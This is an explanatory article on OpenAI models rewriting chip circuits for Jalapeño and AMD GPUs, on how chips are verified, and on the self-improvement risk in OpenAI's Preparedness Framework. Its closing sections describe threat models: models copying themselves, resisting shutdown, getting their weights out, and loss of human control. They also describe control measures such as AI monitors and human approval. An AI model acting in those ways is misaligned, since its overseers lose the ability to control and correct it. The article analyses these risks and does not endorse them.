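# AI models designing AI chips and the self-improvement risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

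## How are AI chips designed, and why might AI that designs them improve itself?

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which describes how its AI models improved circuits in chipmaker AMD's flagship graphics processor (GPU) and in Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip of its own design. AMD has already included some of the changes in a chip design that it sent to the factory.

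AI models run on chips of this sort, so journalists soon raised the idea of AI that improves itself. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026) ran the headline *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* ("AI begins to optimise its own 'brain'"). Two days later 快科技, another Chinese site, described a closed loop in which AI models help design the hardware that runs them, in *AI造芯真能成！一年的活5个月干完* (2026), but added that the benefit to AMD's commercial chips would show only in later products. In Germany, Schilling expressed the same idea in the title *KI optimiert KI-Chips* ("AI optimises AI chips"). Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, opened with the engineering and with a year of chip development "allegedly" compressed into less than five months.

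OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement as one of three risks in its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Whether better chips amount to worrying self-improvement depends a good deal on what the chips do and how engineers make them.

### Training and inference

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with the user's input. During training, computers set the weights by feeding the model enormous amounts of text, comparing its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusting the weights to improve the prediction. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or do a piece of work. Training and inference make different demands on hardware. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia, the largest maker of AI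 chips, dominated the market for training, while a wider range of chips could handle inference.

Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products, over and over. GPUs suit this work because their makers originally built them to draw images, which also takes many small calculations that can run side by side. The MI355X, AMD's top data-centre GPU in late 2025, contains ten small pieces of silicon in one package and 288 gigabytes of fast memory. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it can perform more than 10 petaflops, or ten million billion calculations a second, on the short, imprecise numbers that AI models often use.

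An inference chip gives up some of a GPU's versatility. According to Jon Peddie Research, GPUs support a broad range of workloads, while a specialised chip optimises particular functions and so needs less power and simpler circuits. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* draws on OpenAI's patents to describe the chip as a grid of calculating units that loads the model's weights once and keeps them in place while the input streams past. Moving data around a chip uses power, so a chip that moves less data can do more work with the same electricity. OpenAI reports that Jalapeño serves more AI work per unit of power and responds faster.

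OpenAI planned to use its Jalapeño chip for customer queries, Axios reported in *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). It did not design the chip for training, so it remains heavily dependent on Nvidia and others, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

An inference chip can help produce new models even if it never carries out the main training run. AI agents use inference when they write a laboratory's code and run its experiments. A model also uses inference during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which it makes many attempts at tasks and learns from the scores.

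### From specification to silicon

Chip design begins with a specification, a document that sets what the chip must compute, how fast, and within what power and cost limits. Architects divide the work among blocks that do arithmetic, blocks that store data, and blocks that move data between the two.

Engineers then describe each block in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which looks like an ordinary program but describes a circuit whose parts all work at once. A clock inside the chip typically ticks billions of times a second. Small memory cells called registers hold values from one tick to the next, and the logic between them computes the new values. That logic has to finish before the next tick, so the slowest stretch of it limits how fast the clock can run.

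雷峰网's *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限* gives an example of these choices. Suppose a circuit must multiply sixteen pairs of 8-bit numbers and add up the products, which takes fifteen additions in any order. If it adds the products one at a time, the last addition has to wait for the fourteen before it. The circuit can finish much sooner by adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, which takes only four layers of additions.

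The engineer must also decide where to put the registers. Each product is 16 bits wide, so registers placed right after the multiplication have to hold 256 bits. After the first layer of additions there are eight sums of 17 bits, or 136 bits in total, and after the third layer there are only two sums of 19 bits, or 38 bits. Registers placed later take up less room but leave more arithmetic to finish before the tick. With floating-point numbers, the format computers use for fractions, the order of the additions also affects the rounding, so an engineer cannot rearrange them freely.

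In the next step, synthesis, a program translates the RTL into standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits from the manufacturer's catalogue that each do something simple, such as combining two bits or storing one. Synthesis programs are good at simplifying logic, but if the RTL already fixes the registers and the number of adders, they have little freedom to try a different arrangement. OpenAI's models worked on the RTL itself, where human designers had made those choices.

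The next step is physical layout, in which software decides where each cell will sit on the silicon and how wires will connect the cells. Savings from the previous step can disappear here. For example, if two adders never work at the same time, a designer can merge them into one, and the circuit will be smaller after synthesis. But data from the far side of the block then has to reach the shared adder through extra switches and longer wires, which may outweigh the savings from removing the second adder. Engineers also have to confirm that signals arrive on time at different temperatures and voltages, despite small variations in manufacturing.

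Throughout, designers judge a design by its power, performance and area (PPA). Area is the amount of silicon used, which affects the chip's cost. The three involve trade-offs, since a designer can usually make a chip faster by adding circuitry or using more electricity. A single PPA percentage therefore doesn't show how much each of the three changed. 快科技 warned that the 14% in the AMD headlines does not mean a GPU that runs 14% faster, because OpenAI had not broken the figure down into power, performance and area.

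The programs for synthesis, layout and checking are called design-automation software, and the American company Synopsys is one of the main suppliers. Engineers have used these programs for decades, so computers have long helped to design their successors. Now an AI model proposes the structure of the circuit, which a person used to do.

Engineers verify a rewritten circuit with an equivalence check, a formal test in which software proves that the new circuit behaves exactly as the original did. They need a proof because testing every input can take too long. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and a computer that tested a billion of them every second would need more than 580 years.

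This is fairly simple as long as the registers stay in place, because the software can compare the logic between them piece by piece. Once a designer moves or removes a register, the software has to check the circuit's behavior over time. 雷峰网 describes a register that also holds a result while the next block is busy. Without it, the circuit may pass every test in which data flows without interruption, then overwrite a result the first time the next block pauses. To rule that out, the software must start from a valid reset state, work out which states of the new circuit correspond to which states of the old one, and show that they continue to correspond for every legal sequence of inputs. Sometimes there are too many states for the proof to finish, which leaves open whether the new circuit is correct.

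In the AMD project, OpenAI used Synopsys software to check that each change preserved a block's behaviour and to measure its PPA. This combination makes chip design unusually well suited to AI, because much other research has no quick way to tell a good idea from a bad one. A model can propose a hundred versions of an adder, and software will reject the broken ones and rank the rest. The later checks are resource-intensive, though, and a model that keeps submitting hopeless candidates will waste those resources.

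When the layout passes its checks, the company sends it to a manufacturer, a step called tape-out. The manufacturer makes a set of masks, which work somewhat like stencils, and uses them to print the circuit onto silicon discs, layer by layer. Unlike a software bug, which a programmer can fix in an afternoon, a mistake found after tape-out is expensive to fix because it may require new masks and another manufacturing run.

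The first chips to come back are engineering samples, which the design team powers up and tests in a laboratory. eWeek's *OpenAI Builds Its Own AI Chip in Latest Challenge to Nvidia* cautions that working samples are far from chips that serve real users at scale and that even experienced chipmakers often need a few revisions. An advanced chip typically takes 18 to 24 months to develop, according to Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved*. OpenAI (2026) reported that Jalapeño took nine months from design to production and credited its own models with part of the speed, alongside the work of its partner Broadcom.

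### Recursive self-improvement

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), published before the first microprocessor, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Later writers, among them Vernor Vinge in the 1990s and Eliezer Yudkowsky in the 2000s, developed the argument. The process became known as recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same faster. Feedback alone does not produce an explosion, because the outcome depends on how large each improvement is relative to the last. Suppose that the first improvement is worth one unit and that each improvement makes possible another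 one *r* times as large. If *r* is one half, the gains shrink each round and add up to two units, whereas if *r* is above one, they grow each round. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treated the returns on reinvested intelligence as the central unknown.

Good's machine outperforms people at everything. In a weaker version of the process, AI speeds up some of the work that goes into the next AI, and people do the rest. The question about chips concerns this weaker version, at least at first.

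### The software loop and the chip-design loop

There are two routes by which an AI model could help to produce a better one.

*Software loop:* AI model → better algorithms and training methods → better AI model, on existing chips.

*Chip-design loop:* AI model → better chip design → new chips → more computing power → better AI model.

In the software loop, a model might find a training method that lets models learn more from the same text, or write a program that wastes less GPU time. The laboratory can use the result on its existing machines, perhaps the same day. Concern about self-improvement has often focused on this loop. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in September 2026 that laboratories may need to slow development as automated research advances and monitoring becomes less reliable.

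The chip-design loop is long. After a model improves some of a chip's RTL, the chip must still go through layout, tape-out, manufacturing and testing, and data centres must be built to house the finished chips, before anyone has more computing power to train or run a model. OpenAI designed Jalapeño for its own use, so the added computing power from that chip goes directly to OpenAI.

In AMD's case, the link to OpenAI's models is a purchase. OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs over several generations, which is comparable to the output of several large nuclear reactors (OpenAI, 2025). Some of the new circuits will probably run OpenAI's models, but this is not certain because AMD has not confirmed which products will contain them.

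A laboratory can use a better algorithm at once on every chip it owns, while a better circuit helps only in chips made after the change, which must then be bought and installed. The chip-design loop also depends on more companies. OpenAI can change its own training code, but it cannot make AMD adopt a circuit or make a factory work faster.

Some work on chips still belongs to the software loop because its gains take effect without any new manufacturing. AMD and OpenAI have presented joint work on AI-assisted GPU programming, and OpenAI's latest models help program and tune Jalapeño now that the chip exists.

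The two loops can also reinforce each other, because their gains multiply. Suppose a new chip performs 20% more calculations with the same electricity, and a new training method needs 20% fewer calculations to reach the same result. The laboratory can then do 1.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1.5 times as much training on the same power supply, a 50% gain rather than the 40% from adding the two percentages.

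## What did OpenAI's models change in the chips, and what was gained?

OpenAI's models began work on Jalapeño in early 2025 and later moved on to blocks of AMD's flagship GPU and next flagship CPU. OpenAI also tested five models on two small open-source processors, where it could score every attempt the same way. The models worked on the RTL code of all these chips.

The best-known figures, 14% for AMD and 15% for a Jalapeño multiplier, apply to single blocks or circuits. The gain for the whole chip is smaller because it contains many other parts.

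### Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits

AI chips usually do their arithmetic in two kinds of unit. A matrix unit multiplies large grids of numbers, which is most of the work in running an AI model. A vector unit does the remaining calculations on lists of numbers, such as adding two lists or applying a function to every number in one. 雷峰网 reports that in Jalapeño's vector unit, the models worked on addition, multiplication, conversion between number formats, sums over whole lists, and special functions. In the matrix unit, they worked on low-precision dot products, in which the circuit multiplies pairs of numbers stored in few bits and adds the results.

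Even a circuit that adds two floating-point numbers can be designed in many ways. To add 3.2 × 10⁵ and 4.1 × 10³, the circuit first shifts the smaller number until the exponents match, which gives 0.041 × 10⁵. It then adds the two to get 3.241 × 10⁵, moves the point if necessary, and rounds the result to the number of digits it can store. (A chip does this in binary, but the steps are the same.) A designer can run some of these steps at the same time, or let two operations share one shifting circuit. The new adder must also handle special cases the same way the old one did, including infinity and "not a number", the result of dividing zero by zero.

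According to OpenAI, the models tried different logic for the same calculation, moved work from one clock cycle to another, let different operations share hardware, and reduced the amount of data that registers hold between cycles.

One rewritten multiplier needs about 15% less standard-cell area after synthesis and produces its result in one clock cycle instead of two. A rewritten adder also shrank by about 15% but still takes two cycles. The multiplier is more surprising because faster circuits are usually larger. Removing the registers in the middle of a two-cycle multiplier saves space, but fitting all the logic into one cycle often requires bigger cells.

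The model may have saved the time in the multiplication itself. A binary multiplier works much like long multiplication on paper, writing one row for each digit of the second number and then adding up the rows. Designers can halve the number of rows by handling the digits two at a time, or they can add the rows in a different arrangement. OpenAI did not publish the netlists (lists of cells and wires) from before and after the change, so 雷峰网 could not determine which method the model used.

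A one-cycle multiplier delivers each result sooner than a two-cycle one, which helps when the next calculation needs that result. It does not necessarily do more multiplications per second, because many two-cycle multipliers also accept a new pair of numbers every cycle, before the previous multiplication is finished.

OpenAI estimates that the models' changes reduced standard-cell area by about 13% across the whole vector unit and 10% across the whole matrix unit. 凤凰网科技 reports that engineers confirmed the improvements when they powered on and tested the first chips, which is good evidence that the new circuits work. The percentages are still estimates, because nobody manufactured a Jalapeño with the old circuits for comparison. They also depend on how good the old circuits were. Jalapeño was OpenAI's first chip and the team worked fast, so its engineers may have missed savings that a longer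 project would have found without AI.

Reports disagree about which model did the early work. 凤凰网科技 named GPT-4o, a general-purpose model released in 2024, and so did 快科技's *效率惊人！OpenAI优化AMD旗舰GPU设计* (2026) ("Astonishing efficiency! OpenAI optimises AMD's flagship GPU design"). Both reports appeared within a day of OpenAI's post. Six days later 雷峰网 named o3-mini, a small model from January 2025 that OpenAI had trained to reason step by step before answering. Both models existed in early 2025, so we can't rule out either by date. Two reports support GPT-4o, but they could share a mistake, and o3-mini's training suits the task better. The question remains open, but it matters little here because both models were far weaker than the ones OpenAI had by November 2026.

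### From a smaller circuit to a smaller chip

Suppose a matrix unit fills 30% of a chip and a redesign makes the unit 10% smaller. The chip then shrinks by 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, or 3%. If a vector unit fills another 10% of the chip and shrinks by 13%, that adds 1.3% to the reduction, for a total of 4.3%. The shares of chip area are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any real chip.

The saving may be even smaller, because standard-cell area covers only logic and registers, not the dense memory arrays where chips keep much of their data. If standard cells make up 70% of the matrix unit in the example, a 10% cut in cell area shrinks the unit by 7% and the chip by 2.1%.

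Designers can also keep the chip the same size and fill the space with more arithmetic circuits. If each circuit takes up 90% of its former area, they can fit about 1.11 times as many (1 ÷ 0.9). OpenAI seems to have done something like this. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), AI's work on the arithmetic circuits allowed the team to fit more computing performance into the chip on schedule.

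### How the models rewrite and check a circuit

In the AMD project, the model read the RTL of a block and wrote a new version in SystemVerilog, a standard language for describing hardware. Synopsys software then checked the new version and measured its PPA, and such results can guide the next attempt. When an equivalence check fails, the software can usually produce a sequence of inputs for which the old and new circuits behave differently, which helps locate the mistake.

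The one-cycle multiplier shows why the check must cover timing as well as answers. Suppose the surrounding circuit sends in two numbers and collects the product two cycles later. A new multiplier that delivers the product after one cycle may have replaced it with the next product by the time the circuit collects it. In that case, the chip computes the wrong result even though every multiplication is correct. A model or engineer that installs the faster multiplier must also change the circuit that collects the product.

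Many blocks coordinate data transfers with two signals instead of a fixed timetable. The sender switches on "valid" when it has data, the receiver switches on "ready" when it can accept data, and the data moves only on a clock tick when both are on. A redesigned block therefore has more freedom over when it produces a result, as long as it holds each result until the receiver is ready.

A proof can also make a circuit smaller. For example, a controller that cycles through three states might store the current one in two bits, which have four possible combinations, leaving one unused. If the software can prove that the controller never reaches the unused combination from reset, a designer can safely simplify the logic that would have handled it.

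The PPA measurements matter because a local improvement may not improve the whole block. If a model speeds up the multiplication, the rounding or a control signal elsewhere may then limit the clock speed. Conversely, removing registers can save power outside the rewritten logic, in the network that distributes the clock.

According to 雷峰网, OpenAI did not disclose which equivalence checks it used, how it matched the states of the old and new circuits, or how many versions its models tried in each round. The number of versions would help show how much the method costs to run. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts is practical for almost any block, but one that succeeds once in a hundred thousand may be worth running only on the most valuable blocks.

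### AMD's GPU and CPU

AMD's GPU blocks were harder to improve than Jalapeño because AMD's engineers had already spent years improving them. 雷峰网 notes that late in the life of such a design, even a gain of 1% or 2% can take great effort. OpenAI reports PPA improvements of up to 14% on these blocks. AMD verified single-digit gains on important blocks of its next flagship CPU.

The best evidence that the GPU changes are useful is that AMD, which would bear the cost of a faulty circuit, included some of them in a tape-out. It has added others to its production design files for later versions. Both companies have a reason to present the project well, because OpenAI is one of AMD's largest customers for AI chips and AMD says the two are aligning their plans for future products. But that is hardly a reason for AMD to manufacture a circuit it did not trust.

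The 14% figure is hard to interpret because "up to" describes the best result and the coverage gives no average. The coverage also does not identify the block, which may or may not be part of the design that AMD taped out.

Without a breakdown, it is also unclear what the 14% measures. One common score divides performance by power and by area. Suppose a new block is 5% faster, uses 4% less power and takes up 4% less space. Its score rises by about 14%, because 1.05 ÷ (0.96 × 0.96) ≈ 1.14. Under a different definition, 14% could mean that power fell by 14% while speed and area stayed the same. That would help a data centre short of electricity much more than the 4% power cut in the first example.

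There are no measurements from AMD silicon either, so all of the reported gains are estimates from design software. The effect on a whole GPU would also be smaller. For example, a 14% improvement in a block that accounts for 5% of a chip's power would reduce the chip's power by at most 0.7%.

The project took less than five months, and OpenAI equates it with about a year of ordinary engineering progress. Taken literally, this means the team worked at least 2.4 times as fast as usual. But the comparison depends on how many engineers were involved in each case, and none of the coverage gives those numbers. The estimate also covers only improvements to existing blocks, which is one part of developing a chip.

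OpenAI doesn't say how much people steered the work, which is perhaps the most important missing detail. The model may have acted as a very good assistant, with an engineer choosing the block, suggesting that two operations share an adder, and throwing out the model's weaker ideas. Or it may have done a large part of a specialist's job alone, working through a list of blocks overnight and producing a set of checked designs.

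AMD's engineers had already done the architect's job of deciding what blocks to include and what each should do, and the models had to preserve the behaviour of the blocks they were given. 雷峰网 therefore goes too far in comparing the models to a chief architect. OpenAI was more modest about Jalapeño when it unveiled the chip in June 2026, crediting its models with speeding up "parts of the design and optimization process". Google had already reported similar work in 2025, when it said AI had rewritten an arithmetic circuit for one of its own chips.

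### Tests on two open-source processors

The AMD project cannot show how OpenAI's models compare with one another, because each block is different and engineers may have helped. OpenAI therefore ran a controlled test on PicoRV32 and Ibex, two processors whose designs anyone can download. Both use RISC-V, a free standard for a processor's basic instructions, such as adding two numbers or jumping to a given line of the program. Both work with 32-bit numbers and are tiny compared with a GPU. Claire Wolf designed PicoRV32 to be small, and it takes about four clock cycles per instruction on average. Ibex has a more conventional design and starts one instruction while it finishes the previous one.

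The test had two tasks. In one, the model received the existing RTL and had to increase the processor's throughput, the number of instructions it completes per second. In the other, the model received only a written specification and a template for the processor's external connections, and had to design the rest.

A design scored zero if it failed the functional checks or took up more than 16 times the area of the original processor. Otherwise, its score depended on the average number of instructions it completed per clock cycle on programs the model had not seen, and on the clock speed estimated by Yosys, an open-source synthesis program. A designer can improve one at the expense of the other. For example, a processor that completes 0.25 instructions per cycle at 400 megahertz completes 100 million instructions a second. If a redesign completes 0.8 instructions per cycle but its longer logic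 slows the clock to 250 megahertz, it completes 200 million.

OpenAI scored 9,881 runs, an average of about 490 for each combination of five models, two processors and two tasks. The runs had different limits on how much text the model could produce and read. 凤凰网科技 gives results for runs of about 112,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models work with. The coverage reports scores for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and compares it with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

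| Task | PicoRV32 | Ibex |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the existing RTL | GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average, about twice that of GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average |
| Design from a specification | GPT-6.2 Astra averaged above 0.7 | GPT-6.2 Astra averaged about 0.75 |

For both processors, all five models scored higher when they designed the processor from the specification than when they improved the existing one. The coverage does not name three of the models.

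The doubling of the average on PicoRV32 suggests rapid progress between two models in the same series. Failed designs count as zero, so the average depends on both how often a model succeeds and how good its working designs are. If one model succeeds in 40% of its runs and another in 80%, and their working designs are equally good, the second model's average is twice as high. The doubling therefore does not mean that the newer model's processors ran twice as fast. A higher success rate and better designs are both useful, but only better designs would produce chips that nobody could have made by running the older model more often.

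New designs scored higher partly because a model that starts afresh can arrange everything around speed, while a model that edits existing RTL has to respect how the old design stores its state and executes each instruction. OpenAI also acknowledges that models in the second task can leave out some features of the original processors and still pass. These include some additional instructions and performance counters, which record how many cycles a program has used.

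The area limit is also very loose. A processor fifteen times as large as the original can still earn a good score, although no company would accept that trade-off in a product. AMD's engineers care about every percent of area and power. Yosys also estimates clock speed before layout, and a design may lose some of its advantage during layout. According to 凤凰网科技, future tests would need stricter functional requirements, limits on area, and timing checks after physical design.

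Even so, the test shows that a model can produce a small working processor from a written description, which the AMD project does not show. But engineers have published many RISC-V designs, and the models have probably seen some of them during training. Designing a new GPU block with no public examples to learn from would be a harder test.

### Jalapeño against Nvidia's chips

OpenAI published its first measurements of Jalapeño in August 2026. They come from InferenceX, a public benchmark of how efficiently a system answers requests to an AI model. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs the benchmark, and OpenAI invited it to test the chip in OpenAI's laboratories. SemiAnalysis found that, on several leading open models, Jalapeño beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip it had been able to test, which is unusual for a company's first chip.

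OpenAI compared Jalapeño with two Nvidia systems, the GB200 and the newer GB300, on three AI models that anyone can download. Each request had roughly 8,000 input tokens and called for about 1,000 output tokens.

| AI model | Nvidia system | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt: Jalapeño / Nvidia | Shortest time for a full answer: Jalapeño / Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 / 44,960 | 1.03 s / 1.80 s |
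| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 / 11,781 | 1.65 s / 5.99 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 / 11,862 | 1.56 s / 5.31 s |

Jalapeño therefore did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per unit of power. A system cannot reach its peak output and its shortest delay at the same time, because serving many users together raises total output but makes each user wait longer.

OpenAI also reports a much larger advantage with DeepSeek R1, where Jalapeño handles 104 times as much work per kilowatt as the GB300 at 169 tokens a second for a single user. That is the GB300's top speed, at which it produces about 1% of its peak output. The comparison is relevant to a company that wants to sell very fast answers, but is a poor guide to efficiency in ordinary use.

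The comparison also depends on OpenAI's choice to measure by power. It divided each result by the chip's published power rating, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying the results by these ratings gives the output per chip, on which Jalapeño leads by 11% on GPT-OSS but trails the GB300 by 17% on DeepSeek R1 and by 23% on Kimi K2.5. Measuring by power is reasonable for a company whose data centres are short of electricity, but a company short of chips would look at output per chip. Jalapeño drew at most 550 watts in the tests, so its real efficiency may be better than the table suggests, but a fair comparison would also need the actual power use of Nvidia's chips.

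The circuits that AI rewrote can account for only a small part of Jalapeño's lead. Even if OpenAI used all the space it saved in the matrix unit for more arithmetic circuits, and those circuits needed no extra power and were always busy, the chip would do only 11% more work per watt. Its measured advantage is between 50% and 90%.

The real contribution is probably smaller than 11%, because arithmetic often isn't what limits the chip's speed. During inference, the chip first processes the user's whole input at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then generates the answer one token at a time, and for each token it must fetch large amounts of data from memory. Memory speed usually limits this second phase, so extra multipliers would sit idle while the data is fetched.

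OpenAI attributes the gains to designing the chip, memory, network, software and server racks together. Jalapeño keeps a model's working data close to the circuits that need it, and a large network connects the chips so that a whole request can stay within one system. SemiAnalysis also credits the joint design of hardware and software. TechInsights gives the example of Gluon, a programming system in which programmers, rather than the hardware, assign work to particular parts of the chip. People appear to have made most of these decisions, although AI helped the team explore different implementations.

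AI may have contributed more to the benchmark results through software than through circuits. A chip needs specially written programs, called kernels, to run each kind of AI model well. OpenAI's team used Codex, its coding agent, to bring three open models that were not in the original plan to high performance on Jalapeño within two months. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. The whole model speeds up by less. For example, if those parts took half of the running time and became 1.6 times as fast, the model would run about 1.23 times as fast. This work belongs to the software loop, and much of it remains to be done, since TechInsights considers Jalapeño's immature software a weak point.

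### GPT-Synopsys

OpenAI's next step is to train a specialised model, GPT-Synopsys, with Synopsys. The model is meant to use the whole range of design software as a professional engineer does. According to 雷峰网, it would run the programs itself, read their reports on timing errors, failed checks and area, and propose the next version of the circuit.

This could address a weakness of the work so far. A model that sees only the RTL cannot tell which of its savings will disappear in layout, but it could learn this from the reports produced after layout. Experienced engineers also use these reports to learn which ideas to abandon early. If GPT-Synopsys can do the same, it will need fewer expensive layout runs to find a good design, and engineers will have less to do between attempts.

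OpenAI and Synopsys have announced a project that, according to 快科技, aims to reproduce a chip engineer's entire design and verification workflow. That goes well beyond what OpenAI has demonstrated at AMD, where its models improved blocks that engineers had already designed. The coverage contains no results from the project yet.

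## What does the Preparedness Framework say about AI self-improvement?

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, treated self-improvement as part of a broader risk. The second, published in April 2025 and still in force, gives it its own category with two thresholds. Roughly, a model reaches the High threshold when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a good human assistant would, and the Critical threshold when it can automate AI research or make AI progress five times as fast.

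### From "model autonomy" to a separate category

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy. OpenAI put self-improvement under model autonomy because a model needs some autonomy before it can improve itself, copy itself to outside computers, or acquire money and computing power.

Each risk had four levels, from low to critical. A model reached the high level for autonomy if it could do open-ended machine-learning work in OpenAI's own production code that was "a significant step on the critical path to model self-improvement". For example, it might write a code change that trains a new model to be better at editing code. OpenAI expected such a model to speed up research immediately, but thought the gains might stay limited, partly because models would still have restricted access to computing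 power. OpenAI left this last point out of version 2.

A model reached critical autonomy if it could survive and copy itself in the outside world with little instruction, get its own weights past OpenAI's security, or do AI research with no human help. One example of such research was finding and confirming a method that doubles what a laboratory gets from its computing power. OpenAI warned that a model that could do such research could set off an "intelligence explosion", I. J. Good's term from 1965.

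Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split model autonomy into three parts. AI Self-improvement became a tracked category, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. The other two became research categories, which OpenAI studies without setting High and Critical thresholds. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. The other is autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes a model surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown.

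OpenAI separated self-improvement because it presents a distinct risk, "a hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities", with consequences that could be severe and hard to predict. OpenAI also measures self-improvement with different tests. It had not yet worked out in enough detail how the other two parts would lead to harm.

The split lowered the status of some abilities. Under the 2023 version, a model that could copy itself across the internet and earn enough money to keep running would have been rated critical. Under version 2, that ability alone crosses no threshold, although OpenAI says it could respond by making the ability a tracked category.

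OpenAI also changed how it takes safeguards into account. In 2023 it planned to rate each model twice, before and after adding safeguards, and to release the model only if the second rating was medium or lower. Version 2 has no low or medium level. OpenAI now rates a model's capability first, then judges the safeguards separately. It decided that repeating the capability tests on the safeguarded model was a "flawed approach". For instance, a model may refuse every dangerous request in a test but still comply when a user finds a way around the safeguards.

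### Five criteria for a tracked category

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's companion *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, has a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident.

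OpenAI tracks a risk of severe harm only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable.

Under the Preparedness Framework, a risk is plausible if OpenAI can identify a path from the AI capability to the harm. For self-improvement, the path starts with a model speeding up AI research. New models then gain dangerous abilities faster than OpenAI can test them and build safeguards. Eventually one of those models helps someone cause a disaster, or people lose control of it.

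The harm must also be severe. Faster research does not injure anyone by itself, so self-improvement meets this criterion only because of what the resulting models can do. The other two tracked categories differ because the model contributes directly to an attack.

Measurability is harder to establish because OpenAI needs tests that closely track the potential for harm. A test can measure how often a model completes a research task, but the effect on the pace of research also depends on how people use the model and how much computing power they have. OpenAI calls the acceleration "hard-to-track" but still counts the risk as measurable, which is consistent if a model's research skill is easier to measure than the acceleration it causes.

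An outcome is "net new" if nobody could have achieved it with the tools of 2021, before today's most capable models. A laboratory could speed up its research in 2021 by hiring people and buying chips, but it could not hand the research over to software. Self-improvement therefore meets this criterion fairly easily, at least if it speeds up research more than extra spending alone could have.

Under the last criterion, the harm must be either immediate or without a feasible remedy. Self-improvement takes months, so it can qualify only as irremediable, and OpenAI calls it only "potentially" so. A laboratory that notices the acceleration early can stop training new models, but there may be no remedy if it notices only after losing control of one. The case for tracking self-improvement therefore depends a good deal on how easily a laboratory could miss the early stages.

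These criteria exclude some risks. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because it did not meet the criteria, and now handles it through other policies.

### The High threshold

OpenAI defines AI Self-improvement as the ability of an AI system to accelerate AI research, including by increasing its own capability. The definition also covers a model that helps researchers build a different, better model, even if its own weights never change.

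A model reaches the High threshold if its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". OpenAI makes the comparison with what the same researchers could do in 2024. Each part of this definition affects what counts:

- **Impact.** The threshold concerns the model's effect on OpenAI's work. Test scores are evidence of that effect, but a model could score well and still help little if, for example, researchers had to spend hours checking its code.
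- **Every OpenAI researcher.** A model that transforms the work of one team and barely helps the others would probably fall short.
- **A mid-career research engineer.** This is someone with several years of experience who can write the code for an experiment, run it and fix what breaks. As an assistant, the engineer works on someone else's project, so the researcher can still choose the questions.
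- **The 2024 baseline.** Researchers already had some AI tools in 2024, and only help beyond those tools counts. The baseline also stays fixed, so a model does not drop below the threshold because researchers have grown used to good assistants.

OpenAI treats a model at the High level as a sign that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate", and does not describe it as a disaster in itself. The company needs large investments in safety research, operations and security to be in place by the time a model reaches Critical, and it wants to have made significant progress on them by the High stage.

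The Preparedness Framework lists only security controls as safeguards for High capability in AI self-improvement. These include limiting each employee's access to what the job requires, encrypting data, requiring several people to approve changes to critical systems, monitoring for intrusions around the clock, and hiring outside auditors. These controls make the model harder to steal. A thief who obtained the weights could use the model to speed up AI research without OpenAI's restrictions.

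OpenAI lists more safeguards for the other two categories at the same level:

| Safeguard required at High | Biological and chemical | Cybersecurity | AI Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security controls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards against misuse, for external deployment | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |

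Safeguards against misuse stop people from using the model to do harm. They include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and banning users who keep making them. Safeguards against misalignment deal with a model that pursues harmful aims of its own. For example, OpenAI might have a second AI monitor the model's actions, require human approval for some of them, or restrict the model's internet access.

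The Framework does not require safeguards against misuse for High self-improvement capability, which makes sense because the threshold concerns research inside OpenAI. The lack of required safeguards against misalignment is harder to explain, because the main danger OpenAI describes in this category is a loss of human control, and a model that speeds up OpenAI's research does so while deployed internally. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the new attention to misalignment during internal use, but noted that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against it.

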